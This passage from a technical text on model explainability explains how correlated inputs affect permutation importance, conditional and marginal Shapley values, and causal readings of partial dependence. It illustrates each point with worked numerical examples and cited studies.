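2. Subtract the prediction from the actual weight.
3. Shuffle these differences among the records and add them back to the predictions.

A two-metre person might then receive a weight 12 kg below the usual one for that height, but not a weight of 30 kg.

Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce impossible values. They shuffled such differences for two inputs that each ranged from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.95, and some new points fell outside that range. To avoid this, they convert each input to a bell-curve scale, shuffle there and convert back. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the originals if a *Gaussian copula* describes the inputs, which roughly means that the converted inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution.

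When inputs are highly correlated, ordinary and conditional measures "often give drastically different results", according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). The table shows this difference in the running example, using the rise in mean squared error for three of the models from the previous section.

| Model | x1, ordinary | x2, ordinary | x1, conditional | x2, conditional |
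|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_a = 2·x1 | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| f_b = x1 + x2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.8·x2 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional score of x2 is zero even for the model 1.8·x2, which uses no other input. The outcome is 2·x1 plus noise, so once x1 is known, x2 adds no information about the outcome. A random value from those that usually occur with that x1 predicts the outcome equally well. Conditional importance therefore measures the information an input adds beyond the other inputs. Someone who took it as a measure of which inputs a model uses would wrongly conclude that 1.8·x2 uses neither x1 nor x2.

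The same thing happens with duplicate inputs. If a model receives height in centimetres and in inches, each determines the other, so the only plausible replacement for either is the value already there. Both inputs score zero, even if height is the best predictor in the data. Hooker and Mentch suggest treating correlated inputs as a pair. Shuffling x1 and x2 together, so that each pair of values stays intact, raises the error by 8 for f_a, 7.6 for f_b and 6.5 for 1.8·x2. All three models therefore depend heavily on what the two inputs have in common.

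Refitting the model with an input dropped or scrambled also avoids impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch tried conditional replacement and three kinds of refitting on their ten-input example. All four methods ranked the inputs in roughly the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models, and all gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated. In their formula for linear models, an input's score is proportional to its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that cannot be predicted from the other inputs. For x1 that part is about a fifth of the total, so x1 should score slightly less than x7, whose coefficient is half as large. By contrast, permutation importance in a forest had frequently ranked x1 above x9.

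Both remedies require extra modelling, either of the outcome or of how the inputs depend on one another. Hooker and colleagues also note that when the inputs predict the outcome only weakly, replacing one input with noise and refitting the model may even improve the predictions.

Hooker and Mentch compared the methods on real data by using a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high in ordinary permutation importance but quite low when they scrambled it and refitted the model. They suggest that an analyst using the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which would have made later analysis worse. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from extrapolation. Other inputs, such as the season, probably contain much of the same information as temperature, so its score would fall after refitting even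 if the forest extrapolated perfectly.

### When impossible cases are worth querying

Hooker and colleagues distinguish their aim of learning about the relationship behind the data from a "model audit", in which the analyst takes the model as fixed and describes its behaviour. An auditor may have good reasons to run a model on cases that never occurred. If a lender says its model ignores an input, the auditor can change only that input and see whether the output changes. For the model 1.8·x2, this test immediately reveals the dependence on x2, which the conditional score does not show.

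Models in use also receive unusual records. A nurse may type 30 kg instead of 80 kg for a two-metre patient, and the hospital needs to know whether its dosing model would then recommend a child's dose. Correlations can also change. If builders start to convert warehouses into one-room flats of 80 m², the rent model will have to price them, so its prediction of 700 will matter.

Choosing unusual cases deliberately and reporting each output serves these purposes better than averaging the outputs into an importance score. The hospital can act on knowing what dose its model recommends for a two-metre patient recorded as weighing 30 kg, but it learns little from a permutation score that combines this dose with the outputs for thousands of other shuffled patients.

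If the training data come from a computer simulation, the analyst may also be able to check the model's predictions. Engineers often train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the difficulties in explaining these models. But an engineer can often run the simulation on an unusual combination of inputs, compare the result with the model's prediction, and add the new case to the training data.

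## How credit is divided among correlated inputs

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement also affects Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which an analyst could learn the inputs. The model f_a = 2·x1 has an average prediction of 0 and predicts 2 when x1 and x2 both equal 1. Shapley values therefore divide 2 units of credit between the two inputs, which have a correlation of 0.9.

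The analyst needs v(S), the prediction to expect from knowing only the inputs in S.

| Known inputs, S | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only where the analyst knows x2 but not x1. In that case, marginal replacement fills in values of x1 that average 0, while conditional replacement fills in values that average 0.9, so its expected prediction is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

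With marginal replacement, x1 adds 2 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are 2 and 0. With conditional replacement, the order matters:

- If the analyst learns x1 first, x1 adds 2 and x2 adds 0.
- If the analyst learns x2 first, x2 adds 1.8 and x1 adds the remaining 0.2.

The averages are (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 for x1 and (0 + 1.8)/2 = 0.9 for x2. Conditional replacement therefore gives 45 per cent of the credit to x2, which the model never uses.

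Conditional scores can be nonzero even when the prediction equals the average. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, f_a returns 0, which is its average prediction. The marginal scores are both 0, but the conditional scores are −0.9 for x1 and 0.9 for x2. Given x2 alone, the expected prediction is 1.8, and learning x1 brings it back to 0.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between marginal and conditional values controversial. It uses the common names, *interventional* for marginal values and *observational* for conditional ones, but swaps the citations for the two camps.

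### The case for conditional values

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation for any type of model, assumes that inputs are independent, which lets it replace the conditional values in their definition with marginal ones. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, object that inputs in real datasets are very rarely independent. They warn that when inputs are dependent, the explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

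The best argument for conditional replacement comes from the meaning of v(S). Someone who knows that x2 = 1 has good reason to expect x1 to be about 0.9 and the prediction to be about 1.8. Expecting 0 would ignore what the records show about the two inputs. Aas and colleagues point out that the conditional average is the guess of the prediction that minimises the expected squared error. Conditional replacement also avoids running the model on impossible cases.

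The practical difficulty is that the analyst has to estimate how the unknown inputs vary given the known ones, for every subset of inputs. Aas and colleagues propose four ways to do this:

- Assume that all inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and calculate the answer from their means and covariances.
- Use a Gaussian copula, which allows each input its own distribution.
- Give each training record a weight according to how closely it resembles the case in the known inputs.
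- Use these weights when few inputs are known and one of the two formulas otherwise, because few records resemble a case in many inputs at once.

The tests used simulated data with three and ten inputs, for which the exact conditional Shapley values could be computed. Each experiment used ten training sets of 2,000 records and explained 100 new predictions from each. In the test with a linear model and inputs with bell-shaped distributions, the original Kernel SHAP worked well when the inputs were independent, but all the new versions were more accurate when the inputs were correlated. This is good evidence that the new methods estimate conditional values accurately, though it cannot show that conditional values are the right ones to estimate.

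Conditional scores also depend on which unused inputs the analyst includes, even when the model stays the same. If x1 is the only input in the explanation of f_a, it gets the full 2 units. Adding x2 reduces x1's score to 1.1. Adding an exact copy of x2 as well reduces x1's score to 0.8, and x2 and its copy get 0.6 each.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues use health data on 25,535 Americans to show that an input can receive conditional credit even if the model doesn't use it. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the scores of the other inputs fell. They suggest that such a score could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers left out, but acknowledge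 that an auditor could also find this out by checking which inputs correlate with the characteristic.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a real quantity from the number that the model receives. For example, a patient's weight may affect their blood pressure, but typing a different weight into the record does not change the blood pressure entered there. If an analyst sets some inputs from outside, the others keep their usual distribution:

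E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is marginal replacement. The argument rests on only one causal assumption, that a model's inputs determine its output, so it can be made without knowing how the real quantities affect one another.

Janzing and colleagues' simplest example has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns x1. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average, and conditional replacement credits each input with ¼. The model ignores x2, but they explain that crediting it is consistent with the rule that Shapley values give nothing to a player who contributes nothing, because the rule applies to v, not to f. Learning that x2 is 1 raises v from ½ to 1, so x2 does contribute to v.

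Janzing and colleagues argue that Kernel SHAP was right to use marginal replacement and that only the theory behind it was wrong. They warn against "improving" SHAP in the way Aas and colleagues proposed.

They tested marginal and conditional scores on linear models. In simulations with three and ten inputs, they set some coefficients to zero. They also used smartphone motion data, repeatedly picking four variables and predicting one from the other three. The marginal scores were closer to what they took as the correct attribution, the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. But that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured conditional values. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against conditional values in their simulations, which could hardly have favoured marginal ones.

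Marginal values require running the model on impossible cases. They also vary widely between models that predict about equally well, as the table shows for the four models from the running example at x1 = x2 = 1.

| Model | x1, marginal | x2, marginal | x1, conditional | x2, conditional | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_a = 2·x1 | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| f_b = x1 + x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.8·x2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
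| 4·x1 − 2·x2 | 4 | −2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2 |

Across these models, the marginal score of x1 ranges from 0 to 4, and the conditional score from 0.8 to 1.3. A scientist who could have ended up with any of them may prefer the conditional score because it varies less. But it would mislead an applicant whom a lender rejected using the model 1.8·x2, because changing x1 would not have affected the decision.

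### Whether the question is about the model or the data

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that marginal values suit questions about a particular model and conditional values those about the process that produced the data, so neither is right in general. They illustrate each use with an experiment.

Chen and colleagues examined how Shapley values could help people who want to know how to get a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal Shapley value and again by conditional Shapley value. They then followed each ranking, setting up to ten inputs to their averages, one after another. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional ranking.

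The setup also largely guaranteed this result, because in logistic regression, setting an input to its average changes the log odds by exactly that input's marginal score. The experiment still illustrates what the marginal score measures, but it does not show whether an applicant could change one input without changing the others.

To test how well Shapley values answer questions about the data, researchers used gene activity measured in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value, once using marginal values and once using conditional values. Both rankings found more of the true genes than chance would, and the conditional ranking found more than the marginal one.

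Lasso may drop a true cause and keep a gene that correlates with it. Conditional values give some credit to the dropped genes, so the true cause can still rank highly. But they also credit correlated genes that have no effect. In the running example, x2 gets between 0.7 and 1.0 in all four models, although setting it would never change y.

Changing the model can also spread credit among correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues replaced lasso with elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to keep correlated inputs together. With marginal values, this gave results similar to those from conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours. Elastic net with marginal values therefore seems the better option for a biologist who is free to choose the model.

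Choosing by purpose is sensible, but "true to the data" can make conditional values sound more informative than they are. They reflect how the inputs vary together, which doesn't show whether a given input affects the outcome. An analyst who makes assumptions about how the inputs influence one another can compute causal Shapley values instead. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), these equal the marginal values when a shared cause produces the correlation, as it does here.

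### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

In the table of four models, the sum of the two scores is the same for both kinds of replacement and hardly varies between models. An analyst who reports only this sum need not divide the credit. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the Shapley values of dependent inputs in this way.

*groupShapley* (2021) treats each group of inputs as a single player and computes a Shapley value for it. If the groups are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same group scores, however strongly the inputs within a group correlate. Grouping also reduces computation, since sorting 20 inputs into five groups leaves only 32 subsets.

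*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a theoretical reason for grouping. It proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent certain very simple functions when the data contain even one group of correlated inputs, and it gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

A group score cannot help someone choose between the group's members. If x1 and x2 are two drugs that doctors usually prescribe together, doctors cannot tell from a joint score of 2 which one to stop. Someone also has to decide where each group ends. Age may correlate with income and income with education, and a group that includes everything connected in this way could cover most of the dataset.

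### Methods that adjust for collinearity

Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, searched three databases for explanation methods that deal with correlated inputs and found only seven.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Modified Index Position | Removes the top input, retrains the model and ranks the rest again; inputs that reach the top sooner count as more important |
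| Extended Kernel SHAP | Estimates conditional Shapley values with the four methods of Aas and colleagues |
| Normalised Movement Rate | Measures how much the ranking changes each time the analyst removes the top input and retrains |
| SHAP Cohort Refinement | Explains a case by comparing it with similar cases |
| Multi-collinearity Corrected | Adjusts the other inputs to reduce their correlation with the input of interest before computing its SHAP score |
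| Conditional Subgroups | Uses a decision tree to form groups in which the input of interest depends less on the others, then applies permutation importance or partial dependence |
| Conditional Inference Trees | Estimates conditional Shapley values for categories as well as numbers |

These methods do not all measure the same thing. Extended Kernel SHAP and Conditional Inference Trees estimate conditional values, so they can give credit to inputs the model does not use. Modified Index Position compares several models, so it provides little information about the one in use. In the running example, x2 moves to the top of the list once the analyst removes x1 and retrains, even if the original model ignored x2.

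Salih's review reports no comparison with known answers for any of the seven methods, although Aas and colleagues did make one for extended Kernel SHAP. For Modified Index Position, the review reports that rankings became more stable and less dependent on the choice of model when the researchers first converted the inputs into uncorrelated combinations. For Multi-collinearity Corrected, it says the developers checked the adjustment by calculating covariances and ran the method on several datasets and models.

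The review also states that only one of two collinear inputs gets a high SHAP score. This can happen if the model relies on only one, as a lasso model often does. But f_b = x1 + x2 relies on both, and each gets a score of 1.

#### Additive Effects of Collinearity

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (Salih, 2024) proposes a method called Additive Effects of Collinearity, which fits many regressions with one input each. It scores each input by multiplying the slope of the outcome on that input by a sum of slopes between the inputs.

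In the running example, the slope of y is 2 on x1 and 1.8 on x2, and the slope of either input on the other is 0.9. The published formula multiplies these slopes, giving scores of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for x1 and 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 for x2. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, x1 would wrongly score 2 × 0 = 0, even though raising it would still raise y by 2 per unit. Another problem is that the slopes come from the records, so f_a and f_b get the same scores, and the method describes the data rather than a particular black box.

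Salih tested the method on two simulated datasets and two real ones, about diabetes and wine quality. He compared it with SHAP using the Normalised Movement Rate, where a score of 0 means the ranking of the remaining inputs never changes.

| Dataset | Additive Effects of Collinearity | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated classification | 0.225 | 0.361 |
| Simulated regression | 0.052 | 0.325 |
| Diabetes | 0.107 | 0.179 |
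| Wine quality | 0.201 | 0.337 |

The new method was more stable on all four, but a list of the inputs in alphabetical order would get a perfect score of 0. In the simulated data, Salih's software made seven of the 16 inputs informative for the regression and nine of the 16 for the classification, but he did not use this to check whether either method ranked the informative inputs highest.

#### ExCIR

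Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, present ExCIR, which needs only one pass through the inputs and the model's outputs. They define the score of an input as

n·[(x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)²] / Σ[(xⱼ − m)² + (yⱼ − m)²],

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the input and the output in case j, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, m is the midpoint between the averages, and the sum runs over all n cases. A grouped version, BlockCIR, combines correlated inputs into the weighted average that correlates most strongly with the output, and scores that.

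The formula for the score contains only averages and spreads, although Sengupta and colleagues state that the score captures how an input varies together with the output. Shuffling an input's values would break its link with the output but leave its score unchanged. In the running example, all the averages are 0, so both inputs score 0 for every model. An irrelevant input with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 would score almost 1 if the output had an average of 0 and the same standard deviation.

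One of the paper's tests did have a known answer, because it used simulated data with nonlinear relationships and three true drivers. Two of ExCIR's top three inputs were drivers, compared with one for canonical correlation analysis, a standard method for finding linear relationships. It is hard to see how the published formula could detect nonlinear relationships, so it may contain an error or the experiments may have used a different calculation. In the paper's own summary of the results, BlockCIR scored slightly lower on handling groups of correlated inputs.

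### The impossibility theorem

Removing the correlation would still not make Shapley values a reliable guide to what happens when an input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline, which can be many cases instead of one.
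- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of functions of one input each, each input's score is the score that its own function would get alone.

Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. An invented example shows the problem. Three models predict the risk of a disease from age alone, and all three give a 50-year-old a risk of 20 per cent.

| Model | Between ages 45 and 55 | Average risk over all patients | Score of age |
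|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises by 1 point a year | 10% | 10 points |
| B | falls by 1 point a year | 10% | 10 points |
| C | rises by 1 point a year | 30% | −10 points |

When age is the only input, it has no other input to correlate with, and completeness fixes its score as the prediction minus the average. Age has the same score in models A and B, even though their predictions move in opposite directions around age 50. Models A and C behave identically around that age, but their scores have opposite signs because C predicts much higher risks for people of other ages.

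The same construction works with more inputs. If the model uses only age, then by linearity and completeness the other inputs get a score of zero and age gets the same score as before.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline data lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about, such as ages below 45 or above 55. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside this range with different behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

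Suppose a user then tries to tell from the score whether the output rises or falls with an input. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of correctly identifying a falling model, over all such models, and *specificity* is the same for rising models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The result covers other questions about small changes too, including whether the output depends on an input at all. A score of zero is therefore no guarantee that the model ignores an input.

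The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores could still be informative about the models people actually train. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images, then compared the scores with the effect of changing one input by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images all the methods were about as good as guessing.

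SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties do not make their scores informative about small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as showing something different, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values when the inputs correlate, because they can violate linearity. In f_a, the function of x2 is zero everywhere, so linearity requires a score of 0 for x2, but its conditional score is 0.9. Falling outside the theorem offers little reassurance, because conditional and marginal scores are the same in the example with age alone.

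Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the 50-year-old, running it at ages 49 and 51 shows whether the predicted risk rises or falls with age. If the model also took years of work experience as an input, the analyst would have to decide whether to change that as well.

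## When a score supports a causal conclusion

Running a risk model at ages 49 and 51, with the rest of the record unchanged, is an experiment, so if the outputs differ, the change in age caused the difference. "Correlative" is therefore too weak a term for methods that feed a model altered inputs, such as occlusion, ICE curves and marginal Shapley values. It fits methods that only measure association, such as the one that gave x2 a score of 0.9 for f_a = 2·x1, even though that function does not use x2.

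A causal claim about the world needs more than such an experiment because it depends on how the data arose. Two datasets that look exactly alike can arise in different ways.

### Changing a model's input

Someone who edits a model's input does not have to worry about hidden confounders, as Watson's example of the patient Jack showed. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes an informal test of this kind on a Google image-labelling service. The service gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and "electronic device" to a similar photograph of a light-skinned person. The photographs could have differed in many ways besides skin colour. Users then crudely recoloured the dark hand light beige, and the label changed to "monocular". This shows that the recoloured pixels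 affected the label, which comparing the two original photographs could not show. Google apologised and revised the service but denied any evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone, a broader question that one edited photograph could not settle.

Some researchers instead estimate a model's causal dependence on its inputs from recorded cases. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment. They weight the records so that the treatment is no longer correlated with the other inputs, then estimate its effect on the output. This approach assumes that no unobserved variable influences both treatment and outcome, which is untestable in medicine but automatically true for a model whose inputs are all recorded.

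Khademi and Honavar also assume *positivity*, which roughly means that every value of the treatment can occur with every combination of the other inputs. Strong correlation between inputs comes close to violating this. If x2 were an exact copy of x1, an analyst couldn't tell from any number of records which of them f_a uses. An analyst who can run the model could find out in two runs, by changing one input and then the other.

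Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, define an input's effect as the change in the output when an analyst switches that input and holds all the others fixed. Because a prediction comes after all the inputs and influences none of them, the analyst can estimate this effect without knowing how the inputs influence one another, provided that the data include every common cause.

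*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) concludes from a literature review that explanations from the major algorithms provide "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships". This conclusion is too broad if it includes claims about the model itself. An occlusion score measures how the model's output changed when someone changed the input, so it supports a causal claim about the model, though it may reveal little about the disease or loan the model was assessing.

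### Whether a model has causes at all

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that even these explanations are not, strictly speaking, causal. A trained model is a mathematical function, and f_a returns 4 for x1 = 2 in the same way that 2 + 2 equals 4. A computer that runs the model does contain causes, such as electrical charges in its chip, but a rejected applicant is asking about the model rather than the chip, and the same model would give the same answer on another machine.

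Buijsman still thinks the output depends on the input, in that a different input could have led to a different output. Explanations describe patterns of such dependence, and much of Woodward's account of causal explanation carries over.

Equations work in both directions, so it is unclear why the input should explain the output and not the reverse. For example, if f_a returns 4, then x1 must be 2. Some philosophers reply that a given output usually does not determine a unique input. Buijsman finds this inadequate because some methods calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, and these can return a unique answer. He instead appeals to the order of execution, since any computer that runs the model must have the input before it can calculate the output.

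This brings back the physical process he had set aside, though only to determine the direction of the explanation. The dispute matters little in practice. Buijsman accepts that running a model on changed inputs is the easiest way to learn how it depends on them, as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works. An engineer who suspects a faulty chip needs to know about the causes inside the machine, but a loan applicant usually does not.

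### One dataset and three causal orders

So far, the running example has assumed that a hidden common cause makes x1 and x2 correlate and that only x1 affects y. Other causal structures produce the same data. Suppose all the variables follow bell curves centred on 0 and y has a variance of 20, as it does when the noise in y = 2·x1 + noise has a variance of 16.

| Causal order | How the values arise |
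|---|---|
| x2 → x1 → y | x1 = 0.9·x2 + noise, then y = 2·x1 + noise |
| x2 ← x1 → y | x2 = 0.9·x1 + noise and y = 2·x1 + noise |
| y → x1 → x2 | x1 = 0.1·y + noise, then x2 = 0.9·x1 + noise |

In the first order, x2 could be salt intake, x1 blood pressure and y damage to the arteries. In the second, x1 could be the day's temperature, x2 ice-cream sales and y the number of swimmers. In the third, y could be the severity of an infection, x1 body temperature and x2 pulse rate.

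With suitable amounts of noise, x1 and x2 have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in all three orders, and their covariances with y are 2 and 1.8. If the variables follow bell curves, these figures determine everything else about the data, so we could not tell the three orders apart however many records we had. Li and colleagues use the same three patterns to show why researchers often cannot learn a unique causal diagram from data. In each pattern, the two outer variables become unrelated once the middle one is known.

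The best prediction of y is f_a = 2·x1 in all three cases, but the effects of changing the real quantities differ.

| Causal order | Effect on y of raising x1 by 1 | Effect on y of raising x2 by 1 | Marginal Shapley values of f_a at x1 = x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 → x1 → y | 2 | 1.8 | 2 and 0 |
| x2 ← x1 → y | 2 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| y → x1 → x2 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 0 |

In the first order, raising x2 raises x1 by 0.9 and therefore y by 1.8. In the third, changing either input does not change y, just as cooling a patient with ice does not cure the infection. Zhao and Hastie (2019) give a similar example in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. A teacher can use students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied, but giving a student a few extra points will not change those hours.

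The marginal scores happen to match the effects in the second order. The conditional scores, 1.1 and 0.9, do not match the effects in any of the three cases. Permutation importance is 8 for x1 and 0 for x2 in every case. No other score computed only from the model and the records can distinguish the three cases, because the model and the records are the same in all of them.

An unmeasured confounder allows still more possibilities. Suppose a hidden variable u, with variance 1, influences both x1 and y:

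x1 = 0.8·u + noise

y = b·x1 + c·u + noise,

while x2 = 0.9·x1 + noise. The true effect of x1 is b. The data look exactly as before whenever b + 0.8·c = 2, if the noise in y makes up the rest of its variance. The effect could therefore be 2 with c = 0, or 0 with c = 2.5, or even −1 with c = 3.75. In the last case, raising x1 would lower y, yet f_a would still give x1 a score of 2.

### When partial dependence equals a causal effect

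An analyst who knows enough about the causal order can sometimes read an effect off a correlative method. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observational data. For two inputs, Pearl's formula is

E[y | do(x1 = a)] = (1/n) Σ E[y | x1 = a, x2 = x2ᵢ],

where the sum runs over the n records. Partial dependence has the model's prediction f(a, x2ᵢ) in place of the true average outcome on the right. The curve for x1 therefore shows the causal effect if two conditions hold:

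- The model's predictions match the true average outcome for each combination of inputs.
- The other inputs satisfy the *back-door criterion*.

Zhao and Hastie take the first condition to mean that the model must predict well. Good prediction is not enough when the inputs are strongly correlated. The model f_b = x1 + x2 predicts almost as well as f_a, but its partial dependence curve for x1 has a slope of 1 instead of 2. The model's predictions must also be right for combinations of inputs that never occur in the records, because partial dependence averages over them too.

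The back-door criterion uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A *back-door path* from x1 to y is any route that follows arrows in either direction and begins with an arrow pointing into x1. Such a path can make x1 and y correlated even if x1 has no effect on y. The other inputs satisfy the criterion if x1 influences none of them, directly or indirectly, and if together they block every back-door path.

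Whether an input blocks a path depends on its position on that path. An input in the middle of a chain (a → m → b) or a fork (a ← m → b) blocks the path when the analyst includes it in the calculation. A collider (a → m ← b) blocks the path unless the analyst includes it or anything it influences.

Suppose a school wants to know how tutoring affects exam results. Last year's grade influences both which pupils get tutoring and how they do in the exam, because it decides which class they join. The school therefore has to include the grade. But family income influences both tutoring and last year's grade, and ability influences both last year's grade and the exam result. If income helps pupils get better grades, then among pupils with the same grade, those from poorer families tend to have more ability. Including the grade alone therefore closes one back-door path but opens another, and including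 family income as well closes both. A diagram in Zhao and Hastie's article has the same structure.

Timing can help an analyst judge whether one input influences another. Zhao and Hastie used 58 characteristics of 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable to predict how often people shared them. Editors usually settle the headline late, so it probably does not affect the other characteristics. In the raw data, shares varied by up to 30 per cent with the emotional tone of the headline. In the partial dependence curve, they varied by at most 10 per cent. Even this smaller difference may not be the effect of the headline, because a dramatic event could lead to both an emotional headline and more shares, and the 58 characteristics may not fully capture how dramatic the event was.

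### Conditions that hold for one input and fail for the next

Suppose the order is x2 → x1 → y and an analyst draws both partial dependence curves for f_a. The curve for x1 rises by 2 per unit, which is the true effect. For this curve, the other input, x2, meets the back-door criterion because x1 does not influence it and no back-door path is open. The curve for x2 is flat, although raising x2 by one unit would raise y by 1.8. The criterion fails for this curve because x2 influences the other input, x1.

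The flat curve supports a narrower causal conclusion, that y would stay the same if someone raised x2 and also prevented x1 from changing. That zero change is the *controlled direct effect* of x2, whereas 1.8 is its *total effect*. A doctor who wants to know whether eating less salt will protect a patient's arteries needs the total effect, including whatever passes through blood pressure.

Researchers may choose a regression's control variables so that one estimate has a causal meaning. Each of the other estimates would need its own choice of control variables to have one too. Reading all of them as effects is an error that the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named the *Table 2 fallacy* in 2013, because research papers often list the estimates in their second table.

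Readers can make the same error with a black-box model that has a score for every input. Zhao and Hastie examined two inputs in the Boston house-price data, which cover 506 areas. For one of them, air pollution, they assumed that it influences none of the other inputs, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these other inputs block every back-door path. If so, partial dependence shows the total effect of pollution on prices. Curves from three types of model suggested that prices hardly change with nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding.

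Distance from the city's employment centres is different, because it probably influences several other inputs. In the raw data, prices rise with distance. The individual curves from a random forest fall with distance, so homes closer to the centres cost more when everything else is equal. Both findings can be correct, because people may pay for a short journey to work but avoid central districts with more crime. Someone who compared the partial dependence curves for pollution and distance would be comparing the total effect of pollution with the direct effect of distance.

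### A simulated subscription business

The SHAP documentation contains a longer example, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft, including Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription company and trained a gradient-boosting model to predict who would renew. The model received eight inputs, which did not include how much each customer needed the product or how many bugs each customer encountered.

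Dillon and colleagues had written the simulation, so they could set each input directly, observe how renewals changed, and compare those changes with the SHAP values.

| Input | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more reports, more renewals | none |
| Discount | larger discounts, fewer renewals | small and positive |
| Advertising spending | more spending, more renewals | none |
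| Sales calls | positive, but too small | positive |
| State of the economy | positive | positive, and about the same |

Discounts, advertising and bug reports had the highest overall scores, and all three were misleading. Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs. They are also more likely to report those bugs and to renew. Sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem uninterested. According to the simulation's code, a 50 per cent discount raises the odds of renewal by about 19 per cent. A customer whose need for the product is one standard deviation higher has about 3.5 times the odds, even before counting the effect of need on usage. The difference in need therefore outweighs the effect of the discount, so larger discounts are associated with lower renewal rates.

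The error about advertising has a different source. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently received an upgrade, and usage and upgrades do affect renewal. The model received both inputs, but advertising spending carried information about both, so the training algorithm could build a simpler model by relying on it. An executive would be less likely to notice this error than the one about bugs, because it is plausible that advertising increases renewals.

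The score for the economy was about right because the economy varied independently of the other inputs and of everything unmeasured. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon unless the data contain an experiment.

### What double machine learning can repair

To correct the error about advertising, Dillon and colleagues used *double machine learning*, which works like this:

1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders, and subtract the predictions from the actual spending.
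2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and subtract those predictions from the actual renewals.
3. Measure how what is left of renewal varies with what is left of spending.

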